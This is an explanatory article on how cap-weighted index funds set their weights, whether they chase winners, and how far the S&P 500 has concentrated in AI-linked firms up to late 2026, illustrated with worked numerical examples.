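# Cap-weighted index funds and the concentration of capital in AI firms

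## What a cap-weighted index fund is and why savers use one

An index fund holds the shares on a published list, in the proportions the list sets, so that its return tracks the list's. Fund companies began selling index funds in the 1970s as mutual funds, which investors buy from and sell back to the fund company. In the 1990s they added exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade on a stock exchange like shares. US index funds held $21.9 trillion of shares and bonds in June 2026, according to *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026), a monthly count by the Investment Company Institute, the trade association of US fund companies.

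Most stock indexes weight companies by market value. If one company is worth ten times as much as another, a fund that tracks the index invests roughly ten times as much in it. Since 2023, a few companies whose value depends heavily on artificial intelligence have come to make up a large part of the US stock market. A large part of each dollar that a saver puts into a broad US index fund therefore buys their shares, whether or not the saver has any opinion about AI. Although the fund follows market value automatically, several parties each make part of the decision to send savings to AI firms.

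### How an index sets its weights

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. A company's market capitalization, or market cap, is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A company with a billion shares at $50 each has a market cap of $50 billion.

Ordinary buyers cannot buy all those shares. Founders keep large blocks, governments own stakes, and one company may hold part of another to control it. The remaining shares are the free float. *S&P Float Adjustment Methodology* (2026) explains how S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500 index of large US companies, measures the float. It excludes shares held by officers and directors, private equity and venture capital firms, other listed companies, most government bodies, and any individual who owns 5% or more. S&P sorts holders by type, without trying to guess their intentions, and normally counts shares held by pension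 funds and mutual funds as float.

The result for each company is a fraction between zero and one. If officers and directors together hold 7% of the shares and no other strategic holder has a large stake, the fraction is 0.93. If they hold only 3%, S&P ignores the holding and uses 1.00. But if they hold 3% and other strategic owners hold 20%, S&P subtracts both and uses 0.77.

An index is a list of shares with a rule for how much each one counts. In a cap-weighted index the rule is:

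weight of a firm = (its market cap × its free-float fraction) ÷ (the sum of the same product for every firm in the index)

Take an invented index of three firms.

| Firm | Market cap ($bn) | Free float | Float-adjusted value ($bn) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 90% | 2,700 | 67.5% |
| B | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 20.0% |
| C | 500 | 100% | 500 | 12.5% |
| Total | 4,500 | | 4,000 | 100% |

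A saver who puts $1,000 into a fund on this index buys $675 of A, $200 of B and $125 of C. Without the float adjustment, B would have a weight of 22.2%, so excluding its founders' locked-up fifth lowers its weight by about two percentage points. An equal-weighted index would instead put a third of the money into each firm, and a capped index would limit A to a maximum weight. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology*, S&P offers both kinds, though most of its share indices use float-adjusted market value.

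Under this formula, a fund with $40 billion tracking the three-firm index holds $27 billion of A, $8 billion of B and $5 billion of C, which is 1% of each firm's float. Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani (2026), in *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms*, show more generally that a fund that perfectly tracks a float-weighted index owns the same fraction of every firm's float, equal to the fund's assets divided by the float-adjusted value of the whole index. The fund puts more than five times as much money into A as into C only because A's float is worth that much more.

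### Who decides what

The saver decides how much to invest and in which fund, unless an employer has made that choice through a default pension plan. Picking a broad US fund over a global one, or over bonds, affects which firms get the money, but the saver doesn't choose any particular firm.

The fund manager has little to decide. The Investment Company Institute's *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026) describes the job as buying every security in the index, or a representative sample, so that the fund's value tracks the index. A manager who thought firm A was far too expensive would still keep 67.5% of the fund in it.

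The index provider has more discretion. It writes the rules for which firms enter the index and how to weight them, and its committees have some discretion over which firms to add, as S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Consultation on Treatment of MegaCap Companies* (2026) shows.

Active investors choose holdings by judgement or by a model, and may depart from index weights. When they bid up a firm's shares, its market cap rises and so does its weight in the index. Index funds then hold the firm at the weight set by other people's trading, although their own buying may also move prices. So nobody in this process decides that AI firms as such should receive a saver's money. Active investors value those firms highly, the index provider's rule bases weights on market value, and the saver agrees in advance to accept the resulting weights.

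### Sharpe's arithmetic

Savers choose cap-weighted index funds mostly because they are cheap. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) gives the classic argument that this is reason enough. It divides all the investors in a market into two groups. Passive investors hold every security in the market at its market weight, and everyone else is active, from a hedge fund to a retiree who owns four stocks. Sharpe asserts that the average actively managed dollar earns the same return as the average passively managed dollar before costs, and less after costs.

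The return of the whole market is the weighted average of what passive and active investors earn. Passive investors earn the market return by construction, so active investors as a group must earn it too.

Suppose that over a year firm A's shares return 10%, B's return 5% and C's lose 6%. On the float values in the table, the gains are $270 billion and $40 billion and the loss is $30 billion, so the market makes $280 billion on $4,000 billion, or 7%. Passive investors own a quarter of everything and make 7%. Active investors own the other $3,000 billion. Split them into two equal camps, one of which has loaded up on A:

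| Camp | Holds A ($bn) | Holds B ($bn) | Holds C ($bn) | Gain ($bn) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A enthusiasts | 1,300 | 100 | 100 | 129 | 8.6% |
| A sceptics | 725 | 500 | 275 | 81 | 5.4% |
| All active | 2,025 | 600 | 375 | 210 | 7.0% |

Before costs, the enthusiasts beat the market by exactly as much as the sceptics fall short of it. The average fee on an index ETF that holds shares was 0.14% in 2025, or $14 a year on $10,000, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees Remained Near Historic Lows in 2025*. If research, trading and salaries cost active investors 0.8%, the passive dollar gains 6.86% over the year after costs and the average active dollar gains 6.2%.

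Sharpe accepted that some managers can beat passive funds even after costs, but they cannot all do so, and a saver has to pick the successful ones in advance. He argued that much of the evidence that seemed to contradict the arithmetic came from bad averaging, such as counting a small fund as heavily as a huge one or leaving out funds that had closed.

Sharpe's argument holds even if shares are mispriced. If firm A is heavily overvalued and its share price halves next year, the average actively managed dollar loses the same percentage as a passively managed dollar before costs. The argument compares two ways of owning the same market, and it is a strong reason to prefer a cheap index fund to a typical active fund in US shares. It is not evidence that US shares, or the largest of them, are worth their price.

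### Pedersen's objection

Sharpe's proof covers a fixed set of securities over one period. In two footnotes, he sets aside new listings and assumes that passive investors buy before the period starts and sell after it ends. Pedersen (2018) objected in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* that this leaves out important changes in the market portfolio, which occur when companies list, issue or buy back shares, merge and disappear. An investor who wants to stay at market weights has to trade each time, and the active investors on the other side may get the better price.

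The changes add up. Pedersen calculated that someone who bought the entire US stock market in 1926 and never traded again would have owned only about 60% of it ten years later, because so many new shares had appeared. To keep up, an investor at market weights had to turn over an average of 7.6% of the portfolio a year between 1926 and 2015. (About 2.4 points of that came from mergers and similar events that may need no trading.)

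New listings are one source of this loss. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, on average for less than they trade at afterwards. If the offer price is $100 and the shares open at $115, an index fund that buys after the offering pays $15 more per share than investors who bought in it. Joining the offering does not solve the problem, because informed investors order shares in underpriced offerings, leaving the fund with fewer than it asked for, and avoid overpriced ones, where the fund gets its full order. With new listings at 1.2% of the market a year and a typical discount of 15%, Pedersen put the cost of missing the discount at roughly 0.18% a year.

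Changes to an index impose a similar cost, since traders can buy a stock before it joins and sell it to index funds at a higher price. Pedersen cited an earlier estimate of 0.21% to 0.28% a year for the S&P 500, which now looks too high. In *The Disappearing Index Effect*, Greenwood and Sammon (2024) found that joining the S&P 500 raised a stock's price by an abnormal 7.4% on average in the 1990s, but by under 1% in the most recent decade they studied. In *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?*, Sammon and Shim (2024) used US data from 2002 to 2021 and found that companies are the largest providers of shares to passive investors. Some of the money index funds lose by having to trade may therefore go to those companies rather than to other investors.

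The article discloses that Pedersen is a principal at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm with an obvious interest in active management. Pedersen nevertheless called the low-cost index fund "one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance", judged that the average retail investor would have done well to follow Sharpe, and did not advise savers to leave index funds. The evidence on professional managers is mixed. In the studies Pedersen reviewed, active mutual funds either roughly matched the market before fees and lagged it after fees, or slightly beat it before fees and matched it after fees. One study found that managers who serve large institutions beat their benchmarks by 0.42% a year after fees.

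The objection matters more for the market as a whole than for the single saver. Pedersen suggested imagining a market in which everyone is passive. Every investor would ask for a proportional slice of every new listing at whatever price the seller named, so almost anyone could take a company public at almost any price until enough of the companies failed and confidence collapsed. Index investors rely on others to work out what a firm is worth, especially when it first lists, because investors have had no time to argue over the price.

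### How much of the market is passive

Published figures for the size of indexing range from under a fifth to nearly two-thirds, largely because they use different totals as the denominator. According to the Investment Company Institute, index funds held 63.8% of the money in US funds that invest mainly in US shares in June 2026, with $15.2 trillion compared with $8.6 trillion in active funds. Across all long-term funds, including bond funds, the index share was 53.7%. Both figures are percentages of fund assets, and funds own less than a third of the US stock market. The rest belongs to individuals, pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and others who hold shares directly.

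Index funds that invest in US shares held 19% of the whole market at the end of 2025, active funds 11% and everyone else 69%, according to the Investment Company Institute. Index funds therefore held a little under two-thirds of the shares owned by funds. Ten years earlier, index funds had 11% of the market and active funds 18%. Index funds have grown mostly at the expense of active funds, while everyone else's share has barely changed. The shift was still under way in June 2026, when investors put $65 billion into US share index funds and took $24 billion out of active ones.

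An investor can also index without buying an index fund. Large pension funds often copy an index in-house, and some advisers do the same in a client's own account. Some active managers invest part of their money in their best ideas and hold the rest at index weights, which is known as closet indexing. Index funds held 16% of the US market in 2021. *The passive ownership share is double what you think it is* (Chinco and Sammon, 2024) estimates that the share was 33.5% including these other forms of indexing.

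Their method uses trading volume instead of holdings reports. When a stock joins an index, investors who track the index closely buy it in that day's closing auction, the final batch of trades, because the index adds the stock at the closing price. Dividing the dollars traded in that auction by the stock's index weight gives the amount of money tracking the index. If $5 billion changes hands and the weight is 0.1%, about $5 trillion is tracking the index. Other traders could inflate the volume. Marco Sammon responded to this concern in Rational Reminder's *Episode 322*, a podcast interview, by saying that different stocks that join or leave on the same day imply nearly the same total, which would be odd unless the buyers were trading in proportion to index weights. He counts anyone who does that as an indexer. The 33.5% figure covers only the main S&P, Russell and Nasdaq indices. Adding Vanguard's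 funds, many of which track indices from another provider, brings it to 38.5%.

Becker and colleagues' estimate falls in between, with index-based investors holding 26.2% of US market value in 2023, up from 5.1% in 2004. They used portfolio data to classify an investor as index-based if it held many stocks, traded little, owned a similar fraction of each firm's float, and increased or reduced its positions together. They also included any investor whose name or description declared it an index fund. This method captures foreign funds and closet indexers that a count of US index funds leaves out. A fair range for all money that follows index weights, whatever its legal form, is a quarter to two-fifths of the US market. The 19% figure is better for what savers hold through index funds in the ordinary sense.

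These averages don't apply equally to every firm. Becker and colleagues found that in the US, index ownership peaks at around 30% for companies worth a few billion euros and is lower for the very largest. This is probably because many funds track separate indices of mid-sized and small companies, in addition to the funds that track broad indices. Index investors hold far more dollars' worth of the largest companies, but own a smaller fraction of them than of a typical mid-sized company.

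## How an index fund comes to hold more of one firm

An index fund's holding in a firm can grow because the share price rises, savers put new money into the fund, or the firm joins the index. Only the last two involve buying shares, though people call all three automatic. The difference matters because a fund moves prices through its trades.

Suppose a market has only two firms, with every share in free float. Firm A is worth $60 billion and firm B $40 billion, so A has 60% of the index. An index fund with $10 billion holds $6 billion of A and $4 billion of B, or 10% of each.

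### When the price rises

Investors grow more hopeful about A, and its share price doubles. A is now worth $120 billion in a market of $160 billion, so its weight is 75%. The fund's holding in A has also doubled, to $12 billion, which is 75% of the fund's $16 billion. The manager does not need to trade. The fund owns the same number of A's shares as before, which is still 10% of the firm.

According to a footnote in S&P Dow Jones Indices' methodology, a cap-weighted index needs rebalancing (trades to restore the intended weights) only when share counts, free float or membership change, or when a company returns capital to its owners. A price rise brings a fund's existing holding up to the stock's new weight without any trade. Stance Capital's *The Concentration Trap* is therefore mistaken in describing a loop in which a rising price increases a stock's weight and so forces index funds to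 buy more shares.

When a firm issues or buys back shares, an index fund may have to trade, and these trades can be large on the day. Dimensional's *Another Hidden Cost for Index Funds* reports that closing-auction volume on rebalancing days between 2019 and 2023 was eight to 27 times its usual level, depending on the index. But the fund makes these trades because the number of shares has changed, regardless of what the price has done.

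### When savers add money

Savers now put another $1.6 billion into the fund, which spends it at the current weights. Three-quarters of the money, $1.2 billion, goes to A, which has just doubled in value, and the other $0.4 billion goes to B. But each purchase is 1% of the firm's current value, so if prices don't change, the fund ends up with 11% of each firm.

This holds for any number of firms. If the whole index is worth M and the fund receives an inflow F, it spends F × V/M on a firm worth V. Dividing by V gives the fraction of the firm that it buys:

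fraction bought = F ÷ M

The firm's own value has dropped out, so the fund buys the same fraction of every firm, whether the firm is large or small and whether its price has risen or fallen. (For real firms, this means the same fraction of the free float.)

Say each firm has a billion shares, so that A's price rose from $60 to $120 while B's stayed at $40. Before the rise, the fund could have bought 16 million shares of each firm with $1.6 billion. Afterwards, the same money buys 10 million of each. The fund now spends $1.2 billion on A instead of $960 million, but gets fewer shares of it.

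Dividends work like a small, steady inflow. For the total return versions of its indices, S&P assumes that investors reinvest dividends in the whole index rather than in the company that paid them. A fund that does this spends about $75 of every $100 in dividends from B on shares of A.

### When a firm joins the index

Suppose a third firm, C, worth $40 billion, had joined the index before the inflow, when the fund had $16 billion. The index's total value would have risen to $200 billion, and the fund would have had to own 8% of each firm. It would have bought $3.2 billion of C, paid for by selling $2.4 billion of A and $0.8 billion of B.

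Here the fund goes from owning none of C to owning 8% of it, perhaps in a single day, and sells 2% of each of the other firms. In an index with a fixed number of members, a new member also replaces an existing one, and the fund sells all its shares in the company that leaves. For example, according to CME Group, the S&P 500 was due to add AppLovin, Robinhood and Emcor in September 2025 and drop MarketAxess, Caesars and Enphase.

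The criticism that index funds chase winners is most accurate when stocks enter an index. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Buy High and Sell Low with Index Funds!* (2018), stocks that join an index have usually risen a great deal beforehand, stocks that leave have fallen a great deal, and the pattern reverses over the following year. In an extreme example, the carmaker Tesla's market cap rose by 50% in the month around its addition to the S&P 500 in December 2020, as Vayanos showed in the lecture *Institutional Investors and Asset Prices* (2022).

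### Do index funds chase winners?

Critics of index funds usually object to much more than the buying that occurs when a stock joins an index. Research Affiliates' *Passive Aggressive* (2025) argues that passive strategies reinforce price trends by putting more of their inflows into stocks that have gone up and less into stocks that have gone down. ThinkAdvisor's *Are Passive Funds Getting Dangerous* (2026) similarly complains that $1 of every $3 a saver puts into the S&P 500 buys just seven stocks, those of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla).

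Both descriptions are right about where the dollars go. The seven companies receive a third of the money because they make up a third of the index's value, and the fund buys the same fraction of every company in the index. An investor chasing winners in the two-firm market might instead spend the whole $1.6 billion on A, buying 1.33% of it and none of B.

In a blog post, *When index trackers act as magnifying glasses*, Klement describes two stocks that start out the same size, until by chance one rises and the other falls. Klement argues that the next day's inflow into index funds puts more money into the stock that rose, which pushes its price up further, so index funds magnify a random difference. The last step needs defending, because the stock that rose now belongs to a bigger company, and it may take more money to move its price by 1%. Klement acknowledged this intuition in another post,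 admitting to having long doubted that index funds made the giants larger, since they buy every stock in proportion to its market cap.

Ben Johnson, who ran research on exchange-traded funds at Morningstar, tested whether Vanguard's total US market fund behaved like a momentum strategy, one that buys recent risers. Measured against the usual academic definition of the market, the fund showed no significant momentum between 2003 and 2019. It showed a modest amount when measured against an equal-weighted version of the S&P 500. This is expected, because an equal-weighted index regularly sells stocks that have risen, so almost any fund looks trend-following by comparison. Johnson still thought the word momentum fitted in a looser sense, because cap weights shift over the years towards firms whose earnings are growing.

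Research Affiliates also offers a chart in which "passively owned" stocks lean slightly towards past winners and "actively held" ones lean away from them. The labels are misleading because the firm did not use records of who owned the stocks. It compared each stock's market cap with the company's sales, cash flow and book equity, then called the expensive stocks passive and the cheap ones active. Expensive stocks have often risen and cheap ones have often fallen, so the chart is weak evidence about index funds. Research Affiliates also promotes the alternative, rebalancing towards weights that do not depend on price.

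### What an equal-weight fund does instead

An equal-weight fund has to trade to keep the same amount of money in every firm. Suppose one starts with $10 billion alongside the cap-weighted fund, and A doubles as before. The percentages in the table are the fraction of each firm that the fund owns or buys.

| | Cap-weighted: A | Cap-weighted: B | Equal-weight: A | Equal-weight: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
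| Start ($bn) | 6 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 5 (8.3%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| After A doubles | 12 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 10 (8.3%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Trade to restore weights | none | none | sell 2.5 | buy 2.5 |
| After that trade | 12 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 7.5 (6.3%) | 7.5 (18.8%) |
| Purchase from a 1.6 inflow | 1.2 (1%) | 0.4 (1%) | 0.8 (0.7%) | 0.8 (2%) |

The equal-weight fund sells a quarter of its shares in A because A did well. When new savings arrive, it buys three times as large a fraction of B as of A. Its purchases lean heavily towards small firms, although people sometimes treat equal weighting as the neutral choice.

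The equal-weight S&P 500 holds the same companies as the cap-weighted index but, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices, resets them to equal weights every quarter. Its turnover is also much higher. Tema ETFs' *S&P 500 Concentration* puts it at 7.4% in the first quarter of 2026, against 0.6% for the cap-weighted index.

Equal-weight funds are popular but hold only a small share of the money in index funds. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest one tracking the S&P 500 passed $100 billion in assets in August 2026, after taking in more than $12 billion over the year. Its assets are under 1% of the roughly $15 trillion in index funds that invest in US shares.

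### When savers switch funds

New savings buy equal fractions, but much of the money entering index funds comes out of other funds, which have to sell something first. The effect then depends on what the old fund held. Suppose savers move $1.6 billion into the cap-weighted fund after A has doubled, when A is 75% of the market:

| Old fund's split between A and B | It sells A ($bn) | It sells B ($bn) | Net purchase of A ($bn) | Net purchase of B ($bn) |
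|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight, 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Active, wary of A, 60/40 | 0.96 | 0.64 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Active, at market weights, 75/25 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Active, keen on A, 90/10 | 1.44 | 0.16 | −0.24 | +0.24 |

Elm Wealth's *Do Index Buyers Make Over-Valued Stocks More Over-Valued?* (2016) relies on the 75/25 case. Sharpe's arithmetic implies that active managers as a group hold stocks in proportion to their market value. If savers move money from a representative mix of these managers to an index fund, the managers therefore sell exactly what the fund buys.

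Savers who switch to index funds mostly come from mutual funds, whose holdings are not representative of the market. In *Too Diversified to Win*, the investment firm CFM studied more than 13,000 funds worldwide and found that about 95% spread their money across their stocks more evenly than cap weighting would. By 2024, institutions owned a much smaller fraction of the largest companies than of the average company. The Miami Herald, reporting on a Goldman Sachs note from May 2026, attributed such underweights to diversification limits, risk controls and reluctance to pay high prices. A typical switch therefore probably resembles the 60/40 row, with savers on balance buying the largest companies and selling smaller ones.

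Investors took around $1 trillion out of active equity mutual funds in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and The Star's *Brutal year for stock picking spurs fund exodus* (2025) put the inflow to passive equity ETFs at more than $600 billion. Some of the money that left active funds will have gone into bonds, cash or spending, so the two figures don't measure the same money.

A switch also changes what happens the next time A rises. If the $1.6 billion had stayed in the equal-weight fund and A had doubled again, that fund would have sold $0.4 billion of A. The cap-weighted fund sells nothing, so the market loses a seller. Some active funds also sell as a stock rises. US tax rules broadly limit a diversified fund's positions of more than 5% to a combined half of its assets, and Pastor, Sikorskaya and Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Stock Market Concentration*, found that funds near the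 limits trim their largest holdings. Chicago Booth Review's *The Hidden Cost of the Magnificent Seven* (2026) reports that 171 funds with nearly $1.4 trillion were close to the ceiling at the peak in late 2024. Some of them were index funds, so even an index fund may sometimes have to sell a stock that has risen.

Other active managers buy more of a stock as it rises, many of them because they must stay close to an index. Vayanos gives the example of a manager with 5% in a stock that makes up 10% of the index. If the stock climbs to 20% of the index, the manager's holding grows to about 10%, and the gap widens from five percentage points to ten. To bring the gap back to five, the manager has to buy more of the stock. When a saver leaves this manager for an index fund, there is less of this buying. Managers who hold more than the index weight face the opposite pressure and sell as the stock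 rises.

### When prices fall and savers withdraw

If A's price then halves, the firm's value falls from $120 billion back to $60 billion. The cap-weighted fund's $12 billion holding shrinks to $6 billion and A's weight drops from 75% to 60%, again without the fund trading. If savers then withdraw $1 billion, the fund sells $0.6 billion of A and $0.4 billion of B, which is 1% of each firm. The equal-weight fund, which held $7.5 billion of each firm before the fall, has to buy about $1.9 billion of A to restore equal weights.

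So a cap-weighted fund neither sells a stock because its price has fallen nor buys more to support it. Cap weighting doesn't guarantee that the largest firm stays the largest, although Elm Wealth quotes a Goldman Sachs executive, Timothy O'Neill, as saying that indexing "guarantees that the most valuable company stays the most valuable". If A's value halved again, to $30 billion, A would be smaller than B and its weight in the fund would fall to 43%. If A shrank so much that the index provider removed it, the fund would sell all its shares in A.

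### Equal purchases and unequal prices

So far, the example has assumed that the fund's trades don't move prices. Suppose instead that buying 1% of a firm raises its price by 1%, whatever the firm's size. The $1.6 billion inflow then lifts A to $121.2 billion and B to $40.4 billion, and A's weight stays at 75%. But if the same purchase raises A's price by 2% and B's by only 1%, A's weight rises to 75.2%, and a slightly larger part of the next inflow goes to A.

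Elm Wealth's best guess was that the buying affects large and small stocks equally, because a stock five times as big can absorb five times the buying. This is a plausible assumption about how other investors respond, but it cannot be confirmed from the arithmetic of weights. *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, 2025) presents a model in which passive investors own the same fraction of every firm in the index, yet new money raises the prices of the largest firms the most.

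## How far the US stock market has concentrated in AI-linked firms

The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up about 18% of the index in mid-2015 and about 40% in mid-2026. Most of the companies behind this rise make AI chips, rent out computing power or build AI models. The rise came more from growing profits than from higher valuations.

### Measures of concentration

The top-ten share is the combined weight of the ten largest companies, regardless of how that weight is divided among them. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of each firm's squared weight, does reflect that division. One divided by the Herfindahl index is the effective number of firms, meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same index value.

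Here are two invented indices of five firms, with a top-two share in place of a top-ten share:

| | Weights | Top-two share | Herfindahl index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index X | 30%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 60% | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Index Y | 45%, 15%, 15%, 15%, 10% | 60% | 0.28 | 3.6 |

For X, the sum is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.24, and 1 ÷ 0.24 is about 4.2. The top two firms make up 60% of each index, but Y has more of its weight in a single firm, so its effective number is lower. Five equally weighted firms would have an effective number of five.

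Analysts often multiply the Herfindahl index by 10,000 to avoid small decimals. On that scale, 500 equally weighted firms would score 20. The *S&P 500 Concentration Risk Tracker* (2026), a website that uses the holdings of a large index fund, put the S&P 500 at 185 in April 2026, which is equivalent to an effective number of 54 firms. The five-year average was 142, or about 70 firms. Preston, in *Exploring U.S. Equities*, reported that in July 2025 the effective number reached its lowest level in decades.

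Squaring each firm's percentage share makes the measure depend almost entirely on the largest firms. If ten firms had 4% each and 490 others split the rest equally, the ten would contribute 160 to the score and the 490 only about 7. None of these measures accounts for whether the largest firms are in the same line of business and their stocks are likely to fall together.

### The rise since 2015

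*In the Shadows of Giants* (Edwards and Didio, 2026), by researchers at S&P Dow Jones Indices, provides the longest consistent record. Its figures imply that the top-ten share rose from 17.8% in June 2015 to 38.2% in June 2025. *The 'Great Narrowing'* (Frawley, 2026) uses year-end data and shows a similar rise, from about 19% in 2015 to 40.7% in 2025.

The share rose gradually in the late 2010s and paused in 2022, when large technology stocks fell more than other stocks, according to Firstrade's *Index Concentration Explained*. It climbed again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Silverblatt's *Market Attributes* lists S&P 500 gains of 24% in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Over those three years, the index beat its equal-weight version by roughly 32%, which Frawley describes as one of the largest such gaps on record.

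The chip designer Nvidia rose the most, from a weight of 0.07% when it joined the index in November 2001 to nearly 8% by January 2026. Edwards and Didio list the highest quarter-end weights the other leaders had reached by June 2025: Apple 7.7%, Microsoft 7.3%, Amazon 5.0%, Alphabet 4.4%, Meta 3.1%, the chipmaker Broadcom 2.5% and Tesla 2.4%. The top ten at that date also included JPMorgan Chase, a bank, and Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate best known for insurance, so the top ten's share of the index is not a measure of AI-linked firms' share.

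### Why figures for 2026 disagree

Published figures for the ten largest companies' share in 2026 range from about 36% to 43%. S&P Dow Jones Indices put it at about 40% in May. That figure continues its earlier series and is the best single figure for the year. Fortune (2026) gave 41% in the same month.

The figures differ partly because they come from different dates. The largest companies started the year poorly, and by late February the equal-weight index had returned more than four times as much as the cap-weighted one, according to Scheid (2026). Figures from the spring are therefore lower than those from the previous December.

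Concentration figures also depend on how share classes are counted. Alphabet has two classes of stock in the index, so it takes two places in a list of the ten largest stocks and pushes out another company. Westmount Fundamentals' *S&P 500 Top 10 Stocks by Weight 2026* (2026) counted this way and reached 37.3% in March. The last two stocks on its list made up 4.2% of the index together, so counting Alphabet once and adding the next company would have raised the total by at most 2.1 points. The effect on rankings is larger. On 7 May, US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026) listed the two classes fifth and sixth, but their combined 7.2% made Alphabet the second-largest company.

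The lowest top-ten share, 35.6% in April, appears to be an undercount. The *S&P 500 Concentration Risk Tracker* gave the five largest stocks 26.0% and the Magnificent Seven 30.4%. The difference is about the combined weight of Meta and Tesla, which suggests that the count omits Alphabet's second share class. Adding that class, at around 3%, would bring the top-ten share to between 38% and 39%, and the effective number of firms to a little under 50.

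Lists also differ in whether they use free float, as S&P does, or total market value. Westmount Fundamentals' weights match total market value. For July, the bank Chase put the share at roughly 38%, while *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) put it at about 43%. Share classes alone cannot explain a gap that wide. The higher figure looks out of line, since *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) still put the share at almost 40% in September.

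### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. On 5 November, shares in companies tied to building data centres plunged (Associated Press, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). The worst week ended on 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7% in a day (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). The index lost 8.6% that week and its technology sector lost 12.2%, according to Der Stieg's weekly newsletter, *Beneath the Index* (2026).

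Prices partly recovered the following week, when the index rose 5.6% and technology stocks 7.7%, according to Der Stieg. However, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was still on course for its worst November since 2008. Technology stocks fell again on 4 December, by more than 3.8%, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was well short of its target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

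These falls changed sector weights much less than they changed prices. A sector's new weight is its old weight multiplied by its own growth factor and divided by the index's. In the worst week, technology's weight therefore changed by a factor of 0.878 ÷ 0.914, or 0.96. Technology shares lost 12% of their value, but the sector lost only 4% of its weight, or about 1.5 percentage points, because every other sector fell too.

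Over the three weeks to 4 December, technology fell 6.7% and the index 3.5%, which would have lowered technology's weight by a little over one percentage point. Der Stieg put that weight at 35.1% in the last of those weeks, still above the 32.4% that Westmount Fundamentals gave for March. The top-ten share was therefore probably still in the high thirties. Concentration falls faster when investors sell the largest companies and buy other stocks. This happened on a small scale in the first week of December, when eight of the eleven sectors rose, technology fell and the index was flat.

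### How much of the index is AI

AI-linked firms' share of the US stock market depends on which firms are counted. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) found that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the S&P 500 in October 2026. Its list, adapted from one by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, contains 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight electric and other utilities, and four makers of capital equipment.

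Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis* reports a broad count by the comparison site BestBrokers, which sorted every company in the index by its role in the AI economy. BestBrokers placed 218 companies in what it called the AI value chain. Its category of chip and hardware suppliers alone has less than a third as many companies.

| Group | Companies | Share of S&P 500 | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
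| AI chip and hardware suppliers (BestBrokers) | 28 | 18.1% | July |
| Magnificent Seven (Greenberg) | 7 | 33.8% | June |
| Technology sector (Der Stieg) | not given | 35.1% | December |
| AI-related companies (Bianco) | 41 | 48.7% | October |
| AI value chain (BestBrokers) | 218 | 62.0% | July |

The narrower groups differ from the broad ones in more than strictness. The Magnificent Seven include Tesla, which mostly sells cars, and leave out Broadcom. Morningstar's *Stock Market Concentration Has Surpassed Its 1930s Peak. Should Investors Worry?* (2026) points out that the technology sector leaves out Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which index providers classify under communications and consumer goods. The sector also includes software and hardware firms that have little to do with AI.

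Each of these lists counts either all of a company's value or none of it. Amazon's shops and warehouses, for example, count as AI because Amazon also rents out computing power. A measure based on the share of each company's profit that comes from AI would be lower, but companies rarely publish that share.

Bianco's list comes closest to covering companies whose value depends heavily on selling, building or powering AI. It is reasonable to estimate that such companies make up about half the index, and that the few giants most people have in mind make up about a third. Neither figure measures whether AI systems manage the companies.

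The boundary matters because utilities appear to depend less on AI than the direct AI stocks do. J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculated that the 28 direct AI stocks on an earlier version of Cembalest's list rose 195% after November 2022, while the eight utilities rose 66%. Utilities benefit from AI's demand for electricity, but they also sell power to homes and factories, so a fall in AI spending would probably hurt them less.

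### Profits and valuations

A company's weight can rise because it earns a larger share of all profits, or because investors pay more for each dollar it earns. Frawley found that in 2015 the top ten companies had about 19% of the index's value and about 19% of its earnings. In 2025 the top ten had 41% of the value and were expected to produce 32% of the earnings.

The two causes multiply together:

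share of value = share of earnings × relative valuation

Relative valuation here is the top ten's price-to-earnings ratio divided by that of the whole index.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of value | 19% | 41% |
| Share of earnings | 19% | 32% |
| Relative valuation | 1.00 | 1.28 |

In 2025, investors paid nearly 50% more per dollar of expected earnings for the top ten companies than for the other 490. If investors had valued both groups alike, the top ten would have made up 32% of the index. By this estimate, profits account for 13 points of the 22-point increase in the top ten's share since 2015, and higher valuations account for the other nine. The top ten were not all the same companies in both years, so this compares two different groups.

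For the period since ChatGPT appeared, profits explain even more. Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management found that the share prices of 42 AI stocks rose 190% and their earnings 153%. For the rest of the S&P 500, prices rose 26% and earnings 19%. The price of a dollar of earnings rose about 15% for the AI stocks and 6% for the others, a much smaller gap than the one in earnings growth. But he chose the 42 stocks knowing which companies had done well, so they were bound to show strong profits.

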